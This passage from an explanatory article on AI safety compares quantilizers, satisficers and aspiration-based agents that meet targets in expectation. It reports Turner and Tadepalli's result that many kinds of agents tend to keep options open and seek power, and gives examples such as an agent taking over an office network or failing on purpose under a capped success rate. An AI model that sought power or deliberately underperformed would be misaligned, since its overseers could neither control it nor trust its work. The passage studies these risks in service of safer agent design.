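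The guarantee depends on how safe the starting distribution is. If people often did something dangerous, the quantilizer could do it up to 1/q times as often. This factor can also grow over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which people choose 1% of the time. People would cause it once in a million attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 10% could choose each action 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

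MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid Armstrong's problem because handing the task to a maximiser would be very unlikely under the starting distribution. This protection weakens if people often delegate such tasks to programs that maximise.

### Do satisficers tend to gain power?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, examine which outcomes different kinds of agents favour as their goals vary. They use "power" to mean a position from which an agent could do well under a wide range of goals, usually because it has kept its options open.

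In Turner and Tadepalli's example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player immediately if he goes left. If he goes right, he survives and can end the game at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments. A maximiser chooses the outcome with the highest utility. A satisficer, as they define it, chooses at random among all outcomes whose utility is at least a set level, here 3.

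| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | survives | survives |
| 5 | 2 | survives | survives half the time |
| 10 | 2 | dies | survives half the time |

On average over the six assignments, each agent survives two thirds of the time. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two assignments and equally likely to survive or die in the other four.

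Lowering the level doesn't remove this tendency to survive. At a level of 0, every outcome is acceptable, and the satisficer still survives two thirds of the time because two of the three outcomes require survival. The tendency arises because more outcomes require survival than don't, so an agent that ignored its goal and picked an outcome at random would show it too.

The general result concerns a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B that contains n copies of A. In Pac-Man, A is death, B is the two fruits and n is 2. Of all the ways to reassign any utility function's values to the outcomes, at least n times as many make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximisers, satisficers, quantilizers and even agents that minimise utility.

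Several assumptions limit what this implies for an agent with a target.

- The copies must fit a symmetry of the problem. Swapping the outcomes in A with those in a copy must leave the full set of available options unchanged.
- The satisficer chooses at random among acceptable options. If it also considered effort or side effects, its choice would no longer depend on expected utility alone, and the theorem would not cover it.
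- The quantilizer starts from a uniform distribution over options. In the office example, this would raise the starting probability of taking over the network from 0.01% to 25%, and a 10% quantilizer would always do it. Taylor's proposal depends on a starting distribution that makes such plans rare.
- The theorem counts possible goals. It doesn't say how likely people are to choose each one, and designers do not assign utilities at random.

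The theorem also does not show whether gaining power harms anyone. Staying alive in Pac-Man counts as keeping options open, and so does leaving the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, another game Turner and Tadepalli analyse. They argue that an agent that maximises the reward for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps will leave the room under most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside it. However, DQN, an early learning algorithm, could not learn to leave the room under any of the rewards they considered. They speculate that better training methods will make agents easier to direct towards many different goals and therefore more likely to seek power. They add that their results do not prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world.

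### Meeting a target in expectation

An agent could also aim for an expected total within a set range, so that too much is as unacceptable as too little. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a planning method for such agents. The target can cover several quantities. For example, an agent could aim to buy ten apples or oranges in total, for at most €1 each. The method applies to MDPs with finitely many states, none of which can recur.

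An agent that aims for an expected value within a range has no reason to recount endlessly. Suppose it aims for an expected number of paperclips between 9.5 and 10, and assigns probability 0.99 to having made ten and 0.01 to having made none. The expected number is 9.9, which is already within the range. Another recount might raise it to 9.99, but the plan would be no more acceptable. Building a factory that makes a million paperclips would put the expected number far outside the range.

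For a single quantity and an exact target, the method works as follows.

1. Working backwards, the planner finds the lowest and highest expected totals achievable from each state and after each action. Any value in between is also achievable, because the agent can randomise.
2. In each state, the agent freely chooses a candidate action.
3. If that action cannot meet the target by itself, the agent mixes it with one that errs in the other direction, using probabilities that make the average correct.
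4. In the next state, the agent adopts a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest expected totals there.

This rule for updating the target solves Sally's problem. Before the coin toss, her expected number of paperclips can be anything from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top of the range. After a win, the range is 9 to 10, so her target moves to 10 and she refuses the 9 paperclips.

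When the target is a range, the method shifts it and may shrink it as the agent moves to the next state. If the range extends to the highest achievable total at the start, the agent begins as a satisficer, but in later states the range can end below the maximum. Dima and colleagues point out that their agent therefore avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

An agent can meet a target on average and still be unlikely to reach it in a single run. If the agent in the two-step example aims for a mean return of exactly −0.25, the updating rule makes it choose a and b with equal probability after either first reward. It then reaches 0 half the time, compared with 75% for the best policy with the same mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion paperclips has an expected value of exactly ten paperclips. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could prefer actions that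 lead to less variable totals.

The agent may also have to include an extreme plan in its mixture. If one plan makes 8 paperclips and the only other makes 100, the agent has to choose the second plan about 2% of the time to get an expected total of 10. If 10 is the highest expected total it can achieve, the agent has to maximise.

The method can also handle probabilities, since they are a kind of expected value. A designer could require at least a 99% chance of delivering the report and at most a 0.1% chance of locking anyone out of the network. This constrains the side effect directly, but only if the designer has thought of it and the agent estimates its probability correctly. Also capping the chance of success would be a mistake, because an agent with a cap of 99.5% and a plan that was certain to succeed would have to fail on purpose in one run out of 200.

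Since many policies can meet the same target, Dima and colleagues propose using the choice among them to make the agent safer. For example, the agent could favour actions close to those of a default policy learned from people, or avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable. They suggest making actions with better safety scores more likely, but advise against fully optimising these scores, because the agent might then exploit their flaws.

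They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This need not conflict with the finding that agents that choose at random tend to keep their options open, because Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer chooses a final outcome at random and then does whatever is needed to reach it. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.
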